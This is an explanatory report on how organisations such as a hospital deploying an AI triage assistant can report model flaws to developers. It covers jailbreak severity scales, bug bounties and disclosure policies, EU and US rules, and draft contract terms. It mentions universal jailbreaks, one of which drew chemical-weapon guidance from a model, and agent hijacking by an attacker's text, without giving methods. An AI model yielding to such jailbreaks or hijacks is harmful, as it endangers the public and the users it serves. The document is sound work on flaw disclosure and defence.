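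Even for attacks, the four axes leave out much of what a deployer cares about. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Similarly, a high score on CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software vulnerabilities on which Anthropic modelled its proposal, doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision procedure that takes more of the circumstances into account.

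When rating its own faults, the hospital would do better to keep the clinician's severity scores from its red-teaming exercise. At a 2.4% failure rate, the assistant would miss about four of the day's 180 urgent symptoms with the plain prompt, and any of those could be fatal. If it also labelled messages from patients writing in a second language as slightly less urgent, and those patients sent a tenth of the messages, the bias could delay 300 replies a day, most of them by very little. A missed symptom is worse for an individual, but the bias affects many more people, which is a good reason to rate individual and wider harm separately, as FLARE-AI does.

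### Who does the grading

Anthropic's draft doesn't provide for an outside grader. Resilient Cyber argues that a severity scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as a software maker's scores for its own vulnerabilities. Techzine expresses the same suspicion in the title of its article, *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*.

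A developer has reason to prefer a low score, particularly if governments start using the scores to decide which models to restrict. The rule against lowering the provisional level offers less protection than it seems to, because the developer also chooses the scores that go into the sum, and if it judges the capability gain to be zero, no scores are added.

Resilient Cyber favours moving the work to a body with wider membership, preferably OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, which covers more than jailbreaks. The newsletter's author declares that he is a founding member of that project. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, US government agencies and universities. Moving the work to OWASP would therefore give outsiders a say without removing the developers, but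 each company could still grade its own reports under OWASP's rules.

0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty platform for AI, shows what grading by an outsider can look like. It scores jailbreaks with its own formula and says that it uses the scores to sort hundreds of submissions a month. The example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is a jailbreak that works on three of five companies' models and on seven of ten models overall. It can be adapted to two of three forbidden subjects, and the fidelity of its output (roughly, its quality) averages 80%. The score is

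10 × (0.25 × 3/5 + 0.15 × 7/10 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 6.95

Anyone with the test results can check the arithmetic, which is an advantage over a developer's private judgement. But more than a third of the score depends on how many companies and models the jailbreak affects. This is useful to a platform that deals with the whole industry, while a hospital that uses one model has little reason to care whether four others share the fault.

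Outside graders also lack information. The Forum gives its top score for capability gain to a jailbroken model that performs about as well as one without safeguards, and normally only the developer has a version without safeguards for comparison. The OLMo panel had to consult legal experts and look up whether particular chemicals were dangerous. A developer's security team would have similar trouble judging a cardiology message, and it can't know how long a nurse spends on each summary.

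Dividing the work would make more sense. The hospital can rate the harm to patients, the developer can establish how many other customers have the fault, and an outsider can decide when they disagree. The volunteers at DEF CON came closest to the outsider's role, but they could only argue for a participant, and the developer's panel decided. Without an arbiter, the hospital's best protection is the severity row in its own report. If a clinician has rated the fault high and given reasons, the hospital can ask the developer to explain a lower rating.

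## How does a report reach the developer?

The fault described in the hospital's report makes summaries wrong, but it isn't a security hole and didn't take a jailbreak to trigger, which limits where the hospital can send the report. Developers set up most of their formal reporting channels for security holes and later added a few for the most dangerous jailbreaks. A deployer reporting a wrong summary mostly has to use the same channels as any other dissatisfied customer.

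### Routes for customers

The hospital can start with its account manager, if it has one, or a support ticket. Support staff read the ticket, ask for missing details and pass on whatever they can't solve. Their job is to get the hospital's service working again, so they may close the ticket once they find a workaround, such as a better prompt, even though the model still has the fault. If the hospital buys the model through a cloud host, the ticket goes to the host's staff, who can't change the model's weights and may not know whom to ask. There is little public evidence on how many tickets reach the people who train the model. The hospital can ask for a written answer on whether those people have reproduced the fault.

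Anthropic also monitors a user-safety email inbox for reports of erroneous, biased or offensive responses from its Claude models. On its transparency hub, it invites API users, which could include the hospital, to report safety issues to that inbox. Of the company's published channels, this one most clearly covers a summary that omits chest pain. Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that reporters should be able to stay anonymous and take part while the developer reproduces and repairs the flaw, and they point out that an email address alone doesn't support this. An email address also doesn't help the developer sort incoming reports.

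Feedback buttons take less effort. Under Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, people can report an inaccurate, biased or harmful output with a thumbs-down button in the product. But the hospital's nurses work in its own portal, so the hospital would have to build such a button and forward the results. Even in Anthropic's own business products, an administrator can decide whether staff may submit feedback. A hospital might well turn the feature off, since a complaint about a summary could include a patient's message.

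Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), two AI safety researchers, tried the equivalent buttons in Google's products. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they report that they could label a response offensive or unsafe, but Google neither acknowledged the complaint nor offered a way to track it. On a separate form for legal complaints, Google warned that it might not act. Buttons like these can show a developer that complaints have risen since an update. But few nurses would notice a lost symptom, so they would seldom report one this way.

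In an early-access programme, a developer lets selected customers try a model before release, when it can still change the model without disrupting anyone's service. The hospital would run its 500 messages on the new model, compare the results with the current model's and report any new failures. It would have to repeat the test at release, in case the developer had changed the model in the meantime. The best-documented offers of early access are for groups other than deployers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered outside researchers up to $25,000 for finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful subjects, in a system Anthropic had not yet released. According to Quartz, Anthropic has also promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models. Neither offer is evidence that deployers' tests have changed a model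 before release.

A customer can also agree to share data routinely. Logs of live use would show the developer failures that nobody had thought to test for, but a hospital's logs are full of patients' details. The test set is much easier to share because the hospital invented the messages. The developer could then run them on every new version without waiting for a complaint. It might also train on them, so the hospital has to hold some back. Holding back 100 is too few, because at the reported failure rate of 2.4%, an unchanged model would have a 9% chance of passing 100 independent messages. With 200, the chance is below 1%.

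The hospital should also check what the developer may do with the data. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), for example, allows the company to use, store, share and publish participants' submissions indefinitely. A hospital could accept such a term for invented messages but not for logs.

### Disclosure policies and bug bounties

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out what outsiders may test, where to send their findings and what the company will do in return. It often includes a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who follow the rules. A bug bounty also pays for qualifying reports.

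Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical faults in the company's websites and software. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to act promptly, but sets no deadline for a fix. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written notice first. Anthropic's public bug bounty had similar terms in May 2026, and excluded jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The policy and the bounty terms give different email addresses for reporting such problems, and neither clearly extends the three-day promise to those emails.

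Anthropic's private bounty pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that draws out detailed answers about biological threats. Accepted applicants get free access to Anthropic's latest model with the current classifiers. They also sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

Anthropic has since added an unpaid programme, with looser terms, for reporting jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers.

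OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It accepts several kinds of fault in AI agents, such as when an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private information. The attack must work at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may also pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and a discrete step would fix them. The hospital could try this exception because a missed heart attack is harm, but it can't see inside the model and so couldn't name the step that would fix the flaw.

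OpenAI's bounty for jailbreaks is also private. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was making a temporary bounty on biological risks permanent and doubling the top reward to $50,000. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

These rewards are fairly new. In Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), an Anthropic executive said that many developers' bounties excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic was then offering up to $15,000. The higher prices suggest that developers value these reports more, that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or both.

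Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google instead refers people to the buttons in its products, and SpaceXAI refers them to a safety email address.

### Reaching several developers

A flaw often affects more than one company. The coordination centre CERT/CC has dealt with such flaws in ordinary software since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how it handles reports. They arrive through a platform called VINCE, which FLARE-AI also connects to. Specialists review each report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers, vendors and firms that build the technology into other products. They can then publish a note about the flaw and give it a CVE identifier,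 a standard label that everyone can use for the same vulnerability.

CERT/CC can't force a company to fix anything, but it can set a time-limited embargo, so no company can keep the finding secret indefinitely. It's less clear whether its staff would accept a report of a lost symptom, which isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense.

Developers can also inform one another. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind one of the jailbreak scales, has brokered an agreement to share information among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An organisation that only deploys AI, such as a hospital, can't submit anything through this agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use it.

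In the table below, "none stated" means that the company's published description gives no such term, though a private agreement may include one.

| Route | Who may use it | Flaws accepted | Secrecy | Acknowledgement | Deadline for a fix | Other developers told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account team or support ticket | Customers | Any problem with the service | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Not as a matter of course |
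| Early access | Customers the developer selects | Anything found before release | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Shared logs or tests | Customers who opt in | Anything the data shows | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Feedback button | Users of the developer's own product | Any bad response | None stated | None from Google when tested | None stated | None stated |
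| Anthropic's user-safety inbox | Users, including API customers | Wrong, biased or harmful responses; jailbreaks | None stated | None stated | None stated | Reporter has to tell them |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy and public bounty | Researchers who follow the rules | Security holes in software and infrastructure | Until Anthropic gives notice | Three business days | None; "promptly" | Reporter may tell them |
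| Anthropic's private bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Agreement, even after a fix | None stated | None stated | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Anyone | Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks | Until the parties settle the timing | Unclear | Unclear | Reporter may tell them |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply | Hijacked agents, leaks, account abuse; others case by case | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
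| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Agreement | None stated | None stated | Unclear under the agreement |
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Vulnerabilities, including those in AI | Limited embargo | Specialists review the report | Cannot compel a fix | Yes, if staff think it warranted |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Jailbreak data and defences | Shared among members | Does not apply | None known | Other members only |

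### What 264 companies accept

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about reporting than most AI companies do. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) covers 264 vendors whose products depend substantially on AI. The researchers drew the sample from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market-research firm, then looked for reporting channels on company websites, bounty platforms and search engines. The sample includes developers and companies that sell applications, many of which rely on other companies' models.

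Ninety-six vendors, or 36%, had no public channel for reports. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and the rest gave only a contact. Piao and colleagues then sorted the vendors by how they treat reports about AI.

| Approach | Vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accept some AI-related reports or direct them to another channel | 46 | 17% |
| Have a channel but don't mention AI | 115 | 44% |
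| Have no channel, or explicitly reject AI-related reports | 103 | 39% |

Only seven of the 103 vendors in the last row explicitly reject reports about AI. The other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind, perhaps because many are young companies. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still accept reports about it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has fixed some AI vulnerabilities even though its policy doesn't mention them.

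Where policies do mention AI, they more often accept reports of faults that resemble ordinary security holes. Unauthorised access to data is in scope in all nine mentions, and model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it, is in scope in nine of ten. But harmful or insecure output is in scope in only 10 of 22 mentions, jailbreaks in three of 11, and hallucinations in one of seven. The numbers are small, but the pattern matches the current terms of Anthropic's public bounty.

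The flaws that vendors accept reports about differ from those that make the news. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the public AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The true mismatch may be smaller, because the database relies heavily on press coverage, which rarely includes security faults that companies repaired quietly. The study also ended in 2025, before OpenAI opened its public safety bounty, and it couldn't examine private programmes or internal testing.

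The companies explained their exclusions. OpenAI argued that problems with model behaviour aren't standalone bugs that it can fix directly. Meta excluded faults that nobody could reproduce consistently, and Amazon saw no clear security impact to verify. Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

Google's reason is fair when a user tricks a chatbot into being rude to him, but it does not hold for the hospital, where the assistant's output determines how long somebody else waits. OpenAI's reason is stronger, because a bounty normally pays for a particular bug, and a model's general tendency to favour the opening of a message may not come from one. That justifies paying nothing for the report, but the company still needs some way to receive it.

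Piao and colleagues also found that reports can fail to pass from one company to another. They recommend that a firm selling an AI application either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or disclose whose model it uses, so that people can report problems to the developer directly.

### Secrecy and unanswered reports

In an August 2026 essay, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave object to missing reporting channels, indefinite secrecy and developers that don't answer. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit that does AI safety research, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Both have found universal jailbreaks, so they know the reporting channels well and have an interest in better treatment for people who report jailbreaks.

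In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply. This is a single case, told by the person who made the report, but a report this serious deserved an answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may fear creating a record of known risks, which could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this fear influenced xAI, and they accept that understaffing or disorganisation may also contribute.

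Having contacts inside the companies is of limited help. FAR.AI's staff find that developers listen to them but dispute the severity of their findings, decide alone when to update safeguards and don't promise to act.

There is a good case for some secrecy, because anyone can use a working jailbreak published before the fix to obtain dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the private bounties' agreements still apply after the fix and may prevent a researcher from warning a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, wonders in their essay why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

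Anthropic uses fixed time limits when it finds vulnerabilities in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a default of 30 days before publication for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest, or less if a patch comes out first. Anthropic may allow 14 more days if the software's maintainer is making progress. The comparison with its own bounty isn't entirely fair, because a software patch usually closes a specific hole, whereas people may be able to adapt a blocked jailbreak until it works again. That is a reason to withhold the prompts, but it doesn't explain why the public can't learn that a safeguard failed and how long the repair took.

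Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could notify governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and publish how long repairs take.

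They overstate one complaint, that a researcher outside the bounties has no safe way to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons directly to a developer. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats and mentions no application or secrecy agreement, though it doesn't promise a reply. Their criticism is more accurate for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

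Much of the dispute doesn't affect a paying deployer. The hospital has no reason to join a private bounty, so it wouldn't have to sign the bounty's secrecy agreement, although its supply contract may include confidentiality terms. It also runs less legal risk when it sends invented patient messages to its own assistant than a researcher does when asking a model for weapons instructions. The hospital already has an account and a contract with the developer, and usually a contact there whose job is to reply.

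Unanswered reports are a problem for both researchers and deployers, though a deployer can threaten to take its business elsewhere. That might get a large hospital group a call back, but probably not a village clinic. Researchers and deployers also both depend on the developer to decide how serious the flaw is and whether to tell competitors. The exclusion of ordinary errors from reward programmes hurts deployers more. A researcher with a universal jailbreak on biology can apply for a $50,000 reward, while the hospital reporting the missing chest pain can only file a support ticket or perhaps write to an inbox.

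### Too many reports

Even a developer that welcomes reports needs people to read them, and AI has made plausible reports easy to write. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the system of CVE identifiers, held an online forum about this on 30 July. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants described reports increasing tenfold or more, with many duplicates and false alarms. Some AI-assisted reports cited files and functions that didn't exist. Obviously bad reports had become rarer, but this saved little time because false reports now looked as professional as true ones and took longer to disprove.

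Participants repeatedly described triage as the main bottleneck, and many mentioned backlogs and burnout. A minority had noticed no meaningful change. These accounts come from people who chose to attend, and they concern software vulnerabilities in general, so they don't measure what reaches AI developers. But for its public bounty, Anthropic already warns that it may close false or theoretical reports from scanners or AI, and it requires reporters to validate their findings and supply a working demonstration.

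Too many weak reports can cause a team to find fewer real flaws, even if more real flaws are reported. Suppose a developer's staff can examine 40 reports a day. They used to receive 30 a day, and 12 of those described real flaws. Now they receive 300, of which 24 describe real flaws, and they examine 40 at random. The last row adds an automated filter that removes 90% of the worthless reports but also 10% of the good ones. The figures are hypothetical.

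| Situation | Reports a day | Real flaws among them | Real flaws the staff examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| After it, no filter | 300 | 24 | 3 |
| After it, with a filter | 49 | 22 | 18 |

The filter helps a great deal, but it also discards two or three real flaws a day that no human sees. Several speakers at the CVE Program's forum wanted people to keep checking automated decisions. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine are developing a tool called MINT that checks whether the files named in a report exist and writes a summary for a person to validate. Other participants said that AI already helps them reproduce faults and draft records, though for many the extra reports took more time than AI saved.

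The hospital's report should do well under this kind of inspection because it includes 500 results that the developer's staff can rerun. A filter designed for security reports could still reject it, so the hospital would be wise to call its account manager as well.

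## What do laws and contracts require?

A developer can usually ignore the hospital's report without breaking a promise, because most reporting channels set no deadline for a fix and many don't guarantee a reply. Laws and contracts could require both a deadline and a reply. In the European Union, the AI Act will require some deployers to report faults, but usually to the company that sold them the finished system, which may not have trained the model inside it. The United States has no general duty of this kind. A customer with enough bargaining power can get much of what the law and reporting channels don't provide written into its contract.

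### A finding under the EU's AI Act

The Act's reporting duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Others serve purposes listed in an annex, including choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. Lawyers could argue about whether the hospital's assistant is high-risk, because it sorts patients by urgency but works from everyday messages. Suppose it is, and the hospital bought it ready-made from a software firm. The firm is then the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

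The EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026 and in force from 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, in which four articles deal with a finding like the hospital's.

Under Article 26, the hospital, as a deployer, must monitor the assistant as the provider's instructions describe and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay, and stop using the assistant. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator. In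 draft guidance, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial law, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

*Article 72* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life. The data "may be provided by deployers", but the article gives the provider no power to demand a deployer's test results. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but it now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a template.

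Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the regulator within 15 days of the provider or the deployer learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or involves a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, but it may not alter the system in a way that could spoil the investigation without first telling the authorities.

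An incident counts as serious only if it has led to certain kinds of harm, such as death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. If a nurse opens the full message in time to prevent such harm, Article 73 requires no report, though the hospital may still have to report the risk under Article 26. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, so if the assistant is a medical device and a patient dies, the firm reports the death under medical-device law instead.

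Article 20 comes closest to requiring a repair. A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Those requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy, so the firm could not dismiss lost symptoms as a matter of preference, though it could still argue that 2.4% is accurate enough. If the system presents a risk, Article 20 also requires the provider to investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem.

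The Omnibus postponed some of these duties.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Provider corrects a system that breaks the rules | 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 25 | Companies in the supply chain agree on information and help | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployer monitors, reports and suspends use | The same dates |
| 72 | Provider monitors its system after sale | 2 August 2026, on paper |
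| 73 | Provider reports serious incidents | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The Omnibus amended parts of the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73 but did not change its starting date of August 2026, and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73* still gave that date in September. However, the article that defines high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then it is hard to tell which systems a provider would have to monitor, so the duties in both articles will probably begin in practice when that definition applies.

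Many systems will have longer to comply. If the hospital is already using its assistant when the high-risk rules begin, the rules will apply to the assistant only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. So for some years there will be little evidence of whether Article 26 makes deployers report more.

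### When the provider didn't train the model

In this version of the example, the hospital's report legally has to go no further than the software firm, which can rewrite a prompt but can't change the model's weights. The hospital group in the original example built the assistant itself and put it into service for its own use. It would therefore normally be both provider and deployer, and Article 26 would require it to report to itself.

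Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the developer that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This mainly obliges the developer to help the provider. It doesn't expressly require the developer to accept a report, reproduce a fault or fix it, although a provider could try to negotiate all three as "other assistance". The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

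The same article covers a deployer that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. For example, a hospital that used a general office chatbot to triage emergency patients would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would then have to disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. It can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying in advance, in about one sentence of its terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

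A separate chapter of the Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also track and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that breach these duties.

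The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with that chapter. Developers that sign its transparency section agree to publish a contact for companies building on their models and normally to answer requests for documentation within 14 days. Those that sign the safety section, which covers only the most powerful models, agree to gather information after release, for instance through user feedback and reporting channels, and to tell other companies how to report serious incidents to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety section, and Meta declined to sign.

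The code can oblige a developer to act on a deployer's report, but mainly after serious harm has occurred. A developer that signed the safety section must report a death to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. That deadline would apply if the hospital told the developer that a patient had died after a bad summary. A report of twelve failures on invented messages would not set a deadline, although the developer could use those failures to prevent such a death.

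A company that builds on a model can also complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the Act, and attach its own evidence. The hospital's test results would qualify as evidence, but the hospital would have to show an infringement, and a model can have a serious flaw even if its developer has broken no rules.

### Federal agencies and banks in the United States

In the United States, a deployer's duties depend mostly on its industry. Federal agencies have some of the clearest duties. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises the executive branch, issued memorandum M-25-21 on agencies' use of AI. An agency must test a "high-impact" AI system before deployment, monitor it afterwards and take account of feedback from users and the public. A system that triages patients at a veterans' hospital would probably count as high-impact. If the agency can't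 inspect the model, it can send queries and examine the answers, or give test data to the vendor and ask for the results.

A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to seek contract terms that allow regular monitoring and evaluation and require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. It also forbids vendors to train publicly or commercially available models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. An agency that wants the developer to learn from the failures it finds must therefore consent or send invented examples.

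Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, comes closest to requiring a reporting channel. Vendors of language models must give users a way to report outputs that break the administration's "unbiased AI" principles, which concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality. An error such as a summary that omits chest pain doesn't fit either principle very well. The vendor may also be a reseller that can't change the model, so the agency's contract would have to require it to pass reports on to the developer.

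On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance for banks, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, though many people still cite SR 11-7 as current. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises a bank to validate any model it buys, or have somebody else do it, even if the vendor won't disclose the code or training data. The bank should learn how the vendor designed the model, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. The guidance also says that feedback from users can improve a model's future development, but it doesn't advise banks to send their findings to the vendor.

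Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A bank that buys a statistical model to predict loan defaults can therefore follow detailed advice on validating it, but SR 26-2 leaves the bank to choose its own controls for a language model it buys to summarise customers' complaints.

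The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which has sections on vendor risk, performance monitoring and testing (OCC (2026)). The framework groups uses of AI into four illustrative tiers according to how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. Riskier uses may call for more rigorous testing. For example, a simple agent that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026)).

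The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Banks will probably still read it closely, because their examiners will have. Regulators had already been asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Such questions give a bank a reason to test, but the results go to the examiner, who, like the bank, can't change the model.

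The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another of the three regulators, has asked for comments on how its technology examinations can distinguish unsafe adoption from well-controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. If an examiner treats a long list of failures found by red-teaming as a sign of bad management, the bank will list fewer failures next time.

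### Medical devices and the states' frontier laws

Hospitals have had to report faulty medical devices for decades. When a device may have caused or contributed to a death, an American hospital has 10 working days to tell both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer. The hospital reports a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. Manufacturers then generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, or five working days if they must act urgently to prevent substantial harm.

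This is the closest existing model for a feedback loop, because the law names the manufacturer as a recipient of reports. But a lot of hospital software doesn't legally count as a device, and the hospital's assistant may not either. Even if it does, the manufacturer is the company responsible for the finished device, and that company may not have trained the language model. A hospital also has no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, although it may do so voluntarily. So the hospital could decide not to report the near miss with the chest pain to anyone outside.

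The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the most capable models and place no reporting duty on ordinary deployers. California's, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also provide a way for members of the public to report them. A hospital could presumably use that channel, but the definition of an incident mostly covers catastrophes. For harm caused by a model's dangerous capabilities, it covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The assistant's lost symptoms fall far below that threshold. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

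The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fits the hospital's needs much better. It recommends monitoring systems after deployment, managing the risks of bought-in components and giving users a way to report problems. The framework is voluntary, but a customer can make any part of it binding by copying that part into a contract.

| Rule | Status | Deployer's role | Must findings reach the model's developer? |
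|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Report risks and serious incidents | Only if the developer is also the provider or distributor |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary for developers | May send reports | No, but signatories agree to provide for some reports |
| OMB memoranda | Binding on federal agencies | Test, monitor and collect feedback | Only if the contract requires it |
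| SR 26-2 | Guidance; not enforceable | Validate and monitor bought-in models, except generative AI and agents | No |
| OCC framework | Guide for examiners | No new duty | No |
| FDA device reporting | Binding on hospitals and manufacturers | Report deaths and serious injuries | Only if the developer is the manufacturer |
| State frontier laws | Binding on developers of the largest models | No duty | No |
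| NIST framework | Voluntary | Monitor and offer users a way to report problems | No |

### Contract terms that would make the loop work

The hospital can use a contract to guarantee that someone who can change the model's weights will read its report, since no rule in the table guarantees this. It might propose these terms as a draft for its lawyers to expand.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
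| Right to test | "The customer may test the service, including by trying to make it fail, using invented data and within agreed limits. The developer will not suspend the account or take legal action because of these tests." |
| Notice of changes | "The developer will give 30 days' notice before changing the model, filters or routing behind a named version. If it must make an urgent change, it will tell the customer within one day." |
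| Named contact | "Each side will name a person and a deputy to deal with reports of flaws. The developer's contact must be able to pass a report directly to staff who can change the model or its safeguards." |
| Response times | "The developer will acknowledge a report within two working days, say within ten whether it has reproduced the fault, and say within 30 what it will do. If the fault could kill someone, the limits are one, three and ten working days." |
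| Confirmation of fixes | "The developer will name the version that contains the change and let the customer retest it before withdrawing the old one. If it decides against a change, it will give its reasons in writing." |
| Permission to share | "The customer may tell regulators and other affected organisations about a flaw at any time. It may publish a description after a fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first, without details that would help an attacker." |

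The response clause sets deadlines for answers but not for repairs. A developer can promise to investigate within ten days, but it may not know how to stop a model from favouring the opening of a message. A repair deadline might tempt it to add a crude filter and call the fault fixed. Written reasons for refusing also help the hospital decide whether to change suppliers.

The clause on sharing has to override any general confidentiality term in the contract, and the right to test has to override restrictions on benchmarking. Developers will probably resist the notice clause most, because they can't wait 30 days to fix a dangerous weakness in their safeguards. The draft therefore exempts urgent changes, but a developer could describe nearly anything as urgent. Requiring a short written explanation after each use of the exemption would make this harder.

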